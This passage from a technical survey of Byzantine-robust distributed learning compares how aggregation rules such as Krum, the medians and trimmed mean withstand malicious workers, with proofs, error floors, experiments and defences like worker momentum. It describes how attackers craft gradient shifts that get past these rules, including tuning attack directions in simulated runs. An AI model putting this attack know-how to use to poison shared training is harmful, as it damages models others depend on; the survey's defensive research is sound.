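With equal noise in many parameters, both allow a shift of about z = 1, and Krum accepts this shift even from a single attacker. In real runs, some honest gradients lie much further out than others, so Min-Max can produce a vector too far away for Krum to accept.

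Their main test trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, ten of them malicious, and batches of 250 images. The table covers attackers who know the honest gradients and gives the best accuracy in each run, averaged over three repetitions.

| Rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tuned to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6% | 36.1% | 23.4% | 9.9% |
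| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 47.1% | 39.8% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 34.2% | 21.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 44.8% | 30.8% | 25.9% | 24.6% |

Krum's 9.9% accuracy is no better than guessing, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Testing Krum with *A Little Is Enough* alone would have given an estimated loss of ten points, but its worst-case loss was at least 44 points. No rule in the table kept half of its accuracy against the tuned attack, though Multi-Krum came closest.

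In this setting, the tuned attack was almost as effective when the attackers had to estimate the honest average from their own data, with Krum losing 43.1 points instead of 43.6. On a second, larger network the difference was greater, with losses of 32.2 points using the estimate and 49.1 using the true average. Krum's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing when only 5% of participants were malicious. Krum can select a reversed gradient from two or three attackers among 50 only if the variance-to-norm ratio is close to 1 or higher, so these batches of 250 images were probably still very noisy.

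The direction of the shift matters as much as its length. Against Krum on MNIST, shifting directly opposite the honest average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while shifting every parameter by the same amount against the sign of its average lowered accuracy by 24.1 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr advise attackers to test directions in a small simulated run with their own data, because the direction that worked best there also worked best in the real run.

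An attack can even improve accuracy. On a data set of customers' purchases, *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the small noise acting as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another plausible reason is that the false vector starts from an average of many gradients. With a small z, it estimates the true gradient better than any single honest vector, which is what Krum normally returns. The tuned attack on the same data set reduced Krum's accuracy to 0.8%.

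Attacks are easier to hide when participants hold different data, because honest gradients are then further apart. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that every attack they tried became more damaging as they made the participants' data less alike. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a modified Krum, likewise notes that the assumption that honest updates cluster tightly fails in this case. It also notes that a vector can be long even when all its entries are small, which is how a small shift in every parameter gets past defences that check one parameter at a time.

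### Attacks since 2024

Newer rules often shorten overly long vectors, or filter out suspicious ones, before aggregating. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that these rules have the same weakness. An attacker can beat them by finding a vector that passes the length limit or the filter, and the paper's attack does this by solving an optimisation problem tailored to each rule. It broke the newer rules on several data sets.

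*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) applies the tuned approach to SMEA, a rule that averages the n − f vectors that vary least in their most variable direction. While the gradient is positive, the attackers send the lowest value that SMEA will keep selecting in later steps, and while it is negative, they send the highest. They also choose which workers to corrupt. If some group of n − f vectors varied little, they would have no room to send extreme values, so they corrupt workers whose absence makes even the least variable group vary as much as possible. The attack supports the paper's argument that false gradients harm a model's performance on unseen data more than poisoned training data does.

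A rule that survives all these experiments may still fail against an attack nobody has tried. Besides the robustness proof mentioned earlier, which limits what any attack can do, Bareilles and colleagues prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of Krum and Multi-Krum. Some arrangement of false vectors causes at least that much error, so if a tester's strongest attack causes much less, a stronger one exists.

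## What is guaranteed when the variance condition fails

Almost every attacked run that researchers have measured violated Krum's published variance condition, so the 2017 convergence theorem does not cover those runs. In their 2022 paper on averaging momentums, Farhadkhani and colleagues linked such violations to the success of the two 2019 attacks and argued that the field needed a different foundation. They also objected that papers made different assumptions about gradient noise, which made their guarantees hard to compare. Some required noise with tails as thin as a Gaussian's, and others required that the noise never exceed a fixed length.

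Their alternative needs only the standard assumptions for analyzing ordinary stochastic gradient descent: a smooth loss, honest gradients that are correct on average, and variance of at most some finite σ². The variance may stay at σ² all the way to the minimum.

### A property of the rule alone

To make this work, they describe the aggregation rule without mentioning noise. A rule F is resilient averaging with coefficient λ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

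‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S)

where x̄_S is the group's average. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest. It contains no probabilities and no true gradient, so a mathematician can prove it once for each rule, whatever the training run. If all honest vectors are identical, the rule must return exactly that vector, as a majority vote would.

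With 25 workers and f = 5, λ is at most 0.5 for minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), 2.0 for the geometric median and 2.2 for a variant of Krum. No rule can have a λ below 0.25.

The largest distance is a crude measure of spread. If 19 of 20 honest workers send the same vector and the last sends one at distance D, the largest squared distance is D², but the average squared distance from the mean is only about 0.05D². *Fixing by Mixing* therefore uses the average. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every group S of n − f of them,

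‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over the vectors in S

This is a stronger property, since every (f, κ)-robust rule is also a resilient averaging rule with λ = √(κ/2). It also led to better bounds. For the coordinate-wise median with 25 workers and f = 5, the 2022 bound on λ was 5.6 for large models and grew with the number of workers. The newer bound is 1.9 and depends only on the share of workers that are attackers.

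### From a threshold to an error floor

Suppose for now that all honest workers draw from the same data, and let V̄ be the average of their vectors in one round. The coefficient κ then limits what attackers can do to training:

1. The honest vectors' average squared distance from V̄ is slightly below σ² in expectation. The definition of κ therefore puts F at an expected squared distance of at most κσ² from V̄.
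2. V̄ equals the true gradient g on average, so the rule's average output lies within √κ·σ of g.
3. If √κ·σ is less than ‖g‖, the average output points less than 90 degrees away from g, and a small enough step lowers the loss on average.

Training therefore makes progress as long as ‖g‖² is greater than κσ². Below that level, called the error floor, the attackers may be able to cancel or reverse the update. This guarantee needs no assumption about the variance-to-norm ratio, because a noisier run just has a higher floor.

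The newer theory still has a threshold, since ‖g‖² > κσ² is equivalent to σ²/‖g‖² < 1/κ, a variance condition with a different constant. Unlike the 2017 theorem, the newer theory allows this condition to fail, but guarantees progress only until it does.

### How small κ can be

An example from *Fixing by Mixing* shows why no rule can be perfect. Suppose 20 workers send 0 and five send 1. If the five are Byzantine, the honest vectors are identical, so a robust rule must output 0. But the Byzantine workers might instead be five of those that sent 0. The honest average would then be 5/20 = 0.25, and the output 0 would have a squared error of 0.0625. The honest spread would be 0.1875, so κ is at least 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3. In general, κ is at least f/(n − 2f).

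The same example shows that robustness reduces accuracy even without an attack. If all 25 workers are honest, their average is 0.2, but the rule still has to output 0. The rule's squared error is then a quarter of the spread.

Any number above a rule's smallest valid κ is also a valid κ, so a published coefficient may reflect a weak proof more than a weak rule. Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest valid coefficient and bound it from both sides. For Krum they prove

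κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) ≈ 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

The proof splits Krum's error into the same two parts as the earlier, shorter argument but weights them optimally, which lowers the constant from the 6 in *Fixing by Mixing* to 5.83. With 25 workers and f = 5, Krum's coefficient is therefore at most 5.83 · 20/15 ≈ 7.8.

Their more important result is the first proof that Multi-Krum is (f, κ)-robust. When it averages m = n − f vectors, the bound is

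κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²

or the Krum bound, if that is smaller. In the same setting, the terms in the brackets are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.25, so the bound is 4/3 · 1.82² = 4.4. The theorem in the paper's February 2026 version prints the inequality the wrong way round, as a lower bound, but the proof establishes an upper one. Averaging only a few vectors gives no provable benefit. With 25 workers and f = 5, the bound improves on Krum's from m = 13 upwards, and it is 5.0 at m = 18.

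The table gives the best proven upper bounds for these rules, using the exact constants in *Fixing by Mixing* for the medians and the trimmed mean.

| Rule | n = 25, f = 5 | n = 25, f = 11 | n = 51, f = 12 | n = 51, f = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 7.8 | 27 | 8.4 | 52 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 4.4 | 27 | 5.3 | 52 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 7.1 | 87 | 8.3 | 324 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 103 | 3.9 | 432 |
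| No rule can be below | 0.33 | 3.7 | 0.44 | 8 |

With 25 workers and f = 5, Krum therefore makes progress while the ratio is below 1/7.8, or about 0.13, and Multi-Krum while it is below about 0.23. Krum's threshold is only slightly higher than the 0.12 from the shorter argument. These bounds apply to the versions that count each vector among its own n − f nearest neighbours.

In the parabola problem, with batches of 50 and a variance of 1/150, Krum's floor is at |x| = √(7.8/150) = 0.23. The published condition stops holding earlier, at |x| = 0.92.

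### How loose the bounds are

Bareilles and colleagues also construct bad cases for each rule. Suppose 12 of 20 honest workers send 1, while the other eight and five attackers send 0. Krum outputs 0 because 13 of the 25 values are 0. The honest average is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.36. The variance of the honest values is 0.24, so κ* is at least 0.36/0.24 = 1.5. A similar construction for Multi-Krum gives a lower bound of 1.33.

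The shifted-vector attack from the previous section does slightly more damage to Krum. When neighbours are counted this way and the honest vectors are all equally far apart, Krum can select one of the attack's five false vectors at a squared distance of up to n/(n − 2f) = 1.67 times the honest spread. Krum's true coefficient in this setting is therefore between 1.67 and 7.8.

Krum's coefficient also stays high when there are few attackers. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, 50 send 1, and a single attacker sends 1. Krum outputs 1, although the honest average is 0. The squared error equals the whole honest spread, so κ* is at least 1. The same argument applies to the geometric and coordinate-wise medians. The trimmed mean averages most of the values, and the bound on its coefficient here is 0.06.

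Multi-Krum should benefit from averaging too, but its proven bound in this setting is 1.3. The bound is loose when there are few attackers. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average and has no error, but the formula still gives κ = 1. The trimmed mean may therefore look better than Multi-Krum in the table only because its proof is tighter.

### When honest workers hold different data

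So far, honest vectors have differed only because of random sampling. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train on their own data, the honest workers' true gradients also differ. Let gᵢ be honest worker i's true gradient, and redefine g as the average of the gᵢ. The goal is now to minimise the honest workers' average loss.

Early analyses assumed that the spread of the gᵢ around g never exceeds a constant G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this fails even for fitting a straight line. Suppose one worker's loss is x²/2 and another's is constant. Their gradients are x and 0, and the spread is x²/4, which grows without limit. They use a more flexible condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity:

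(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖², summed over the honest workers

G measures the disagreement that can remain where the average gradient is zero, and B measures how much the disagreement can grow with the gradient. The two-worker example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1, because its average gradient is x/2.

Larger batches cannot remove this disagreement. As a worker's batch grows, its vector approaches gᵢ, the gradient for its own data, rather than g. In the parabola problem, suppose the examples are sorted by the position of their minimum and each of the 20 honest workers holds one-twentieth of the range. The workers' own minima then lie at −0.95, −0.85 and so on up to 0.95. Even if every worker uses all its data, the spread between their gradients is 0.33 at every x. Krum's floor is at |x| = √(7.8 · 0.33) = 1.6, and Multi-Krum's is at 1.2. Every example has its minimum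 between −1 and 1, so the guarantee does not rule out any model in that range, or even some outside it.

### The convergence theorem

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* combines both sources of disagreement in one theorem. It assumes that:

- The honest workers' average loss is smooth, with constant L, and never falls below some finite value.
- Each honest worker's gradient is correct on average for its own data, has a variance of at most σ², and is independent of the other workers' gradients.
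- The honest workers satisfy the (G, B) condition at every x.
- The rule is (f, κ)-robust, and κB² is less than (1 − 4δ)/(1 + 2δ), where δ is a fixed number below 1/4.
- The learning rate γ is constant and at most δ/L.

The expected squared gradient length, averaged over T steps, is then at most

Δ/(CγT) + 2γLσ²/(C(n − f)) + κ(σ² + G²)·(½ + δ)/C

where Δ is how far the starting loss lies above its lowest possible value and C = ½ − 2δ − κB²(½ + δ). The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is the ordinary noise in an average of honest gradients and shrinks with the learning rate. Setting γ in proportion to 1/√T makes both shrink like 1/√T. The third term does not shrink, and for very small steps it approaches the floor

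κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²)

If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the theorem covers the last step as well as the average. The final loss then exceeds its minimum by an amount on the order of this floor divided by μ.

When workers use all their data, the rule's squared error is at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²), and a step is certain to help only if this bound is less than ‖g‖². Rearranging gives ‖g‖²(1 − κB²) > κG², which explains the factor 1 − κB². If κB² is 1 or more, no gradient is large enough to satisfy this inequality, so the theorem gives no floor.

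With 25 workers and f = 5, the proven bounds on κ require B² < 0.13 for Krum and B² < 0.23 for Multi-Krum. Even the lowest possible κ would require B² < 3.

An example shows why that last limit exists. Suppose 15 of the 25 workers hold data whose loss does not depend on the parameter, so their gradients are always zero. Five honest workers have losses with their minimum at 0, and five attackers pretend to have the same losses with their minimum at 100. The server cannot tell which group is honest, because it would receive the same gradients if the roles were reversed. Among the honest workers, B² is exactly 3.

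Allouah and colleagues prove the general version. No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

They also observed this early failure when training a simple digit classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers. Four robust rules, each combined with a step that averages neighbouring vectors, all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, whereas the limit would have been a half with B = 0.

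### Which parts of the floor are unavoidable

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* proves that its theorem cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. For any G, B and κ with κB² < 1, there is a training problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule for which the final squared gradient is at least on the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). Without momentum, there is also a problem for which the final squared gradient is at least on the order of κσ²/(1 − κB²).

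These results rely on a rule built for the proof, which makes the largest error κ allows in every round. They show that κ alone cannot guarantee a lower floor, but Krum or Multi-Krum may still do better than their coefficients imply.

The lower bound from Allouah and colleagues holds for every algorithm. On the hardest smooth and strongly convex problems, the final loss is at least G²/(8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) above its minimum. With 25 workers, f = 5 and B = 0, that is about 0.04G²/μ. Their upper bound with Krum's coefficient is 3.9G²/μ, about 93 times larger, so a better rule has room to improve on Krum.

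More computation can remove only one of the two parts of the floor. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an error due to data heterogeneity remains however many gradients the workers sample. Its square is at least of the order of κG². The part due to sampling noise can become arbitrarily small if the method combines gradients from many steps. Worker momentum does this, so a second theorem in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* has a floor without σ². This still takes a lot of computation. In the bounds of Shi and colleagues, part of the required number of gradients does not fall as workers are added if the share of attackers stays the same.

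*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* tests uneven data and small batches separately, training a small digit classifier on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers. With batches of 64 and very uneven data across workers, the robust rules did noticeably worse than averaging, and momentum made almost no difference. With batches of one image and similar data on every worker, momentum brought the robust rules from much worse than averaging to about as good.

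### When the floor is too high to be useful

The newer guarantee applies to far more runs than the 2017 theorem, but its bound can be too loose to be useful. For the classifier with a variance-to-norm ratio of 400, Krum's floor allows a squared gradient norm 7.8 · 400, or about 3,100, times the current one. The gradient could therefore become 56 times as long and the run would still satisfy the theorem. Multi-Krum's floor allows it to become 42 times as long.

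A good part of this floor reflects damage that attackers can really do, rather than looseness in the proof. At a ratio of 400, the attack calculated in the previous section turns Krum's average update into −24g, which is 25 gradient lengths from the correct value, g, compared with the 56 that the bound allows.

Allouah and colleagues compared their bound on the error floor with measured losses when fitting a linear model, with 20 honest workers and up to 19 attackers. The bound predicted the losses well when there were few attackers. When attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers, the predicted error was larger than the loss before training. They attribute this to the constants in the proof, since the bound and the measurements still had similar shapes.

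For common convex problems, the requirement on B may exclude Krum. If every worker's loss is convex and the average loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ, Allouah and colleagues show that the (G, B) condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any worker's loss. Since L_max is at least μ, this B² is at least 1. Krum's coefficient κ is at least 1.5 with 25 workers and f = 5, so κB² is always above 1. Even a rule with κ = 1/3 would need L_max to be less than 2μ, and in real problems curvatures often differ by factors of thousands. A particular problem may satisfy the condition with a smaller B², but this would have to be shown.

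The floor is useful where honest workers hold similar data and the noise is low. If the OLMo language models had a noise scale of four documents, Krum with 25 workers and f = 5 would make progress with batches of more than 31 documents per worker, and Multi-Krum with more than 18. An operator can check whether the floor is useful with the measurements already described, by multiplying the variance by κ and comparing the result with the squared gradient length at the start of training. If κσ² is larger, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. If κσ² is a hundred times smaller, the gradient should shrink to about a tenth of its initial length before the theorem stops guaranteeing improvement. For most losses the guarantee applies to an average over the run, so a particular saved model may be worse.

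## Reducing the spread of honest gradients

A robust rule's error floor is proportional to the spread of the honest vectors, so an operator can lower the floor by reducing that spread. Larger batches, worker momentum and variance-reduced gradients all reduce sampling noise but not data heterogeneity. The main remedy for heterogeneity is to mix the workers' vectors before aggregating them.

### Larger batches on a fixed budget

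The easiest way to reduce the spread is to use a larger batch, since averaging b examples divides the variance by b. But most operators have a fixed budget of gradient computations, so doubling the batch halves the number of training steps.

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated the best compromise. Their budget C is the number of steps times the batch size times the number of honest workers. They took an existing convergence bound for training with worker momentum and replaced the number of steps with C/(b(n − f)). As a function of the batch size b, the bound then has the form

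A₀ + A₁/√b + A₂·b

The term A₁/√b is the damage that attackers can do by hiding in the noise, and A₂·b is the penalty for taking fewer steps. Their sum is smallest at b = (A₁/(2A₂))^(2/3). A₁ is zero without attackers and grows with the Byzantine fraction f/n, while A₂ shrinks slightly, so the best batch size grows with f/n. It also grows with the cube root of the budget, so a run with eight times the budget should use batches twice as large.

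The analysis assumes an aggregation rule whose squared error is proportional to f/n. Krum alone does not meet this assumption, because its coefficient κ is at least 1 even with a single attacker. It would therefore likely need large batches whenever there is an attacker.

Experiments support this. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with eight workers using worker momentum. Each run made 160 passes over the data. The attackers used the shift from *A Little Is Enough*. The table gives the final test accuracy.

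| Images per worker | Steps (approx.) | Krum, no attack | Krum, 1 attacker | Krum, 3 attackers | Geometric median, no attack | Geometric median, 1 attacker | Geometric median, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31,000 | **91.1%** | 55.8% | 38.6% | **92.0%** | 83.8% | 63.1% |
| 128 | 7,800 | 89.7% | 75.1% | 56.0% | 90.9% | **89.7%** | 82.1% |
| 256 | 3,900 | 89.2% | 84.5% | 59.3% | 89.3% | 88.0% | **87.6%** |
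| 512 | 2,000 | 86.2% | **85.7%** | 83.4% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 85.0% | 83.5% | **83.5%** | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% |

With one attacker, the geometric median did best with batches of 128 images, and Krum with 512. An operator who chooses the batch size based on a run without attackers would pick 32 for both rules, and a single attacker would then reduce Krum's accuracy by 35 points.

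Large batches reduce accuracy even without an attack, because the model takes so few steps. To recover some of the loss, Yang and colleagues have the server divide the aggregated vector by its own length, so that the learning rate alone sets the length of each step. With three attackers using the shift, this normalisation raised the best accuracy over all batch sizes from 83.5% to 85.9% for Krum and from 87.6% to 89.1% for the geometric median. Against reversed vectors, the geometric median improved from 84.1% to about 91%. Without attackers, normalisation made almost no difference to the best accuracy. Normalisation adds almost no computation, and large batches shorten training. Without normalisation, a run took 2,007 seconds with batches of 32 and 309 seconds with batches of 1,024.

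Neither remedy helped Krum against three workers sending reversed vectors. Its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, at every batch size. Krum's guarantee requires nine workers for f = 3, and this experiment had eight. With n = 8 and f = 3, Krum selects a tiny reversed vector whenever the variance-to-norm ratio exceeds (n − 2f − 1)/(n − 3) = 0.2. Even with momentum and batches of 1,024 images, the gradients were probably too noisy to bring the ratio below 0.2.

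### Momentum at the workers

Momentum reduces noise without any extra gradient computations. Each worker i keeps a running average mᵢ of its gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient Vᵢ:

mᵢ ← β·mᵢ + (1 − β)·Vᵢ

The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps. If the true gradient stays the same and each step's noise is independent, the variance of the running average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. That is a 19-fold reduction at β = 0.9 and a 199-fold reduction at β = 0.99.

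This could make Krum's guarantee practical. For 25 workers and f = 5, the shorter argument requires a batch of 8.6 noise scales per worker. A 199-fold reduction in variance lowers this to 0.043, or about 1.1 noise scales across all workers, which is an efficient batch size. This assumes the best case, in which the gradient barely changes over hundreds of steps.

Many training recipes already use momentum, but they apply it to the averaged gradient. With plain averaging, applying momentum at the workers instead gives the same result, because averaging is linear. El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) point out that this equivalence fails for robust rules, which are not linear. If the server applies momentum after Krum, Krum still selects from the noisy gradients. With 25 workers and f = 5, attackers can get Krum to accept a shift of 1.25σ in every round, and averaging its outputs over time does not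 reduce that shift. If the workers apply momentum with β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the honest vectors falls by a factor of 4.4, and so does the largest shift Krum accepts.

### Straight and curved paths

The true gradient does change during training, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive what this does to the ratio. Let g_u be the true gradient at step u and σ_u² the gradient variance at that step. At step t, the variance-to-norm ratio of the vectors that honest workers send is

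Σ β^(2(t−u)) σ_u² / Σ β^(2(t−u)) (‖g_u‖² + s_u), with both sums over all steps u up to t

where

s_u = 2 Σ β^(u−v) ⟨g_u, g_v⟩, summed over the earlier steps v < u

They call s_u the straightness of the path. It adds up the inner products between the current true gradient and the earlier ones, so it is positive when the gradients keep pointing the same way and negative when they reverse. Three cases show its effect at β = 0.9:

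- If the gradient never changes, s_u approaches 2β/(1 − β) = 18 times ‖g‖², and the ratio falls 19-fold. (The paper gives the maximum as 1/(1 − β), or 10, but its own definition leads to 18.)
- If successive gradients are at right angles to one another, s_u is zero. With gradients of equal length and constant noise, momentum leaves the ratio as it was.
- If the gradient reverses at every step, as when the model bounces between the two sides of a narrow valley, s_u approaches −0.95‖g‖², and the ratio becomes 19 times worse.

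In their experiments, the straightness was positive and grew for about a dozen steps, then fluctuated between positive and negative values. They advise setting β as high and the learning rate as low as possible without harming training in the absence of attackers, since small steps keep successive gradients similar. They also suggest switching to server momentum whenever worker momentum would raise the ratio. However, a server under attack cannot measure the true gradients and the honest variance needed to check this.

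### Accuracy with worker momentum

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared server momentum with worker momentum under each attack, using the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 models described earlier, with β = 0.9 for MNIST and 0.99 for CIFAR-10. Moving momentum to the workers raised accuracy in nearly every setting, by about 5 points on MNIST to about 50 on CIFAR-10 with the coordinate-wise median. On MNIST with 12 of 51 workers attacking, the shift attack lowered accuracy by about 15 points with server momentum and by about 1 point with worker momentum and Bulyan.

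The exception was Krum against reversed vectors with the largest number of attackers it allows. On MNIST with server momentum, the attack took about 30 steps to produce a model that predicted the same digit for every image. Worker momentum prevented that collapse but otherwise helped little. Krum tolerates very little noise with that many attackers, so momentum would have to remove far more of it.

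In some of these runs, El-Mhamdi and colleagues saw the variance-to-norm ratio fall to low values because an attack had ruined the model. An operator who logs the ratio should therefore also check the loss, since a low ratio may come from a model that has stopped learning.

### Why momentum removes the noise floor

The theorem in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* whose error floor contains no sampling noise ties β to the learning rate γ and the smoothness constant L:

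β = 1 − 32γL

A rough calculation shows why this works. The running average covers about 1/(32γL) steps. If each update has length ‖F‖, the parameters move at most ‖F‖/(32L) over those steps, so the true gradient changes by at most ‖F‖/32. The average is therefore only slightly out of date, however many steps it covers. Its variance is about σ²(1 − β)/2 = 16γLσ², which shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. Smaller steps can then reduce the part of the floor that stays at κσ² without momentum. This part goes to zero as T grows if the learning rate is proportional to 1/√T over T steps.

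Momentum does not improve the convergence rate, and the part of the floor that comes from data heterogeneity remains. (One line of the paper swaps G and B in this part, but its theorems state it correctly.) Tests under attack showed the same pattern. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, batches of one image and very heterogeneous data, momentum improved every rule on MNIST under each of three attacks, but all of them still did worse than an average of the honest workers alone. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 gave the same result with batches of four.

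Worker momentum also requires every worker to store its running average between rounds. A phone that takes part in one round out of fifty has only an outdated average to send. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds that running averages drift apart when workers hold different data, which weakens the aggregation rule. The theorem above suggests that this drift raises the heterogeneity floor by at most a constant factor when every worker takes part in every round.

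Xu and colleagues instead apply Nesterov momentum at the server, so the workers need no memory. Their convergence proof assumes that the aggregation rule's average output already points within a fixed angle of the true gradient, an assumption that noise can break. Their method reduces the number of communication rounds but does not replace worker momentum because, as they acknowledge, it is only as resilient as the underlying rule.

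### Attacks spread over many steps

Momentum also protects against attacks that harm the model a little in every round. In the earlier example, 20 of the 25 workers send 0 and five send 1. All the workers could be honest, each sending 1 with probability 0.2, in which case the true gradient is 0.2. Or the true gradient could be 0, with five attackers sending 1. A server that uses only the current round's gradients cannot tell these cases apart, so in one of them its output must be wrong by at least 0.1 in every round.

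The difference becomes clear over time. After 100 rounds of honest noise, every worker's average is close to 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.04. After 100 rounds of the attack, five workers average 1 and the others average 0.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove more generally in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that any method that ignores which worker sent which vector has an error of the order of (f/n)·σ², however long it trains. Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean are such methods when workers send plain gradients. Worker momentum avoids this limit because each vector then includes its sender's past gradients.

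Their own rule, centered clipping, also uses the history at the server. It starts from the previous round's output v and limits how far any one worker can pull the new output away from it:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (Vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Vᵢ − v‖)

With centered clipping, each of the n workers can move the output by at most τ/n, where τ is the clipping radius, so five attackers out of 25 can move it by at most τ/5. The computation takes about as long as a plain average. The radius is hard to choose. If it is too small, the output cannot keep up when the true gradient changes, and if it is too large, the attackers gain influence. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, with three attackers out of eight using the shift and batches of 32, centered clipping reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the geometric median and 38.6% for Krum.

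The previous output v is also a weakness, because attackers can work it out from the change in the model. They can all send v plus a vector of length τ in the same harmful direction. The server doesn't clip these added vectors because none is longer than τ, and v moves in that direction in the next round. *Byzantines Can Also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) presents an attack of this kind.

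Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the server a memory of each worker and use it to remove attackers. In each round, their safeguard method does the following:

1. Add each worker's new gradient to a running sum for that worker, which restarts after a fixed number of steps.
2. Find a reference worker whose sum lies within a distance R of the sums of more than half of all workers.
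3. Permanently remove every worker whose sum lies more than 2R from the reference.
4. Update the model with the average gradient of the remaining workers.

The noise in an honest worker's gradients partly cancels across steps, so after t steps their sum is about σ√t from its expected value. If an attacker shifts its vector by 0.3σ in the same direction at every step, its sum is off by 0.3σt. The two distances are equal after about 11 steps. After 1,000 steps, the attacker's sum is off by 300σ and an honest worker's by about 32σ.

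An attacker who stays below the threshold can do little total damage, so the method has no error floor when all workers draw from the same data. With f attackers among n workers, the number of steps needed is proportional to f²/n² + 1/n. Fewer than ten attackers among 100 workers therefore increase the number of steps by at most a factor of about two, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on honest gradients alone gave about 91.7% accuracy. Krum needs 11 workers to tolerate four attackers, so they also tested Krum with three attackers.

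| Attack | Safeguard, two window lengths | Krum | Krum, 3 attackers | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 21.5% | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 59.7% |
| Reversed gradient scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 12.5% | 28.7% | 23.1% |
| Reversed gradient scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

They designed the last two attacks against their own method. At a scale of 0.6, the server caught none of the attackers and accuracy fell by about two points. At 0.7, it began to catch some, and accuracy no longer fell.

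The method has several drawbacks. To set R, the operator must first run the task on an honest worker. The server must store running sums for every worker, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. The theory also assumes that the noise in a gradient never exceeds a fixed length, which is stronger than assuming finite variance.

Workers' identities must also stay fixed, whereas Krum allows a different set of f workers to be Byzantine in each round. A variant that periodically readmits every worker tolerates some swapping of identities and lets machines return after a temporary fault. If anyone can join the run, however, a removed attacker may return under a new name. The method also does not suit workers with different data, because an honest worker with unusual data strays steadily in one direction, as an attacker does.

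### Variance-reduced gradients

A running average combines gradients from several past versions of the model, so it is always slightly out of date. Variance-reduced methods correct for this. Let G(x) be the gradient a worker computes at parameters x from the examples it has just drawn. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, use the following update, where η plays the role of 1 − β:

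vₜ = G(xₜ) + (1 − η)·(vₜ₋₁ − G(xₜ₋₁))

The worker computes G at both the new and the old parameters. The difference between the two results estimates how much the true gradient has changed, and most of the noise cancels because both use the same examples. In the parabola problem, where an example's gradient is x − a, the noise cancels completely. The estimate then has as little variance as ordinary momentum and no delay.

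This takes twice as much gradient computation per step and requires the loss on every example to be smooth. In return, the worst-case number of steps needed to bring the gradient's length down to ε grows like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁴, so making the gradient ten times shorter takes about 1,000 times as many steps instead of 10,000. Earlier variance-reduced defences were more demanding, because some store a past gradient for every training example and others occasionally compute the gradient over a worker's full data set.

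Li and colleagues also propose double momentum, which takes a running average of the running average. They prove that it has about half the variance of ordinary momentum when η is small. But it also doubles the delay, and ordinary momentum with η halved has the same variance and delay. Double momentum's main advantage is that it reduces compression error in their main setting, where workers save bandwidth by sending only the largest entries of each vector.

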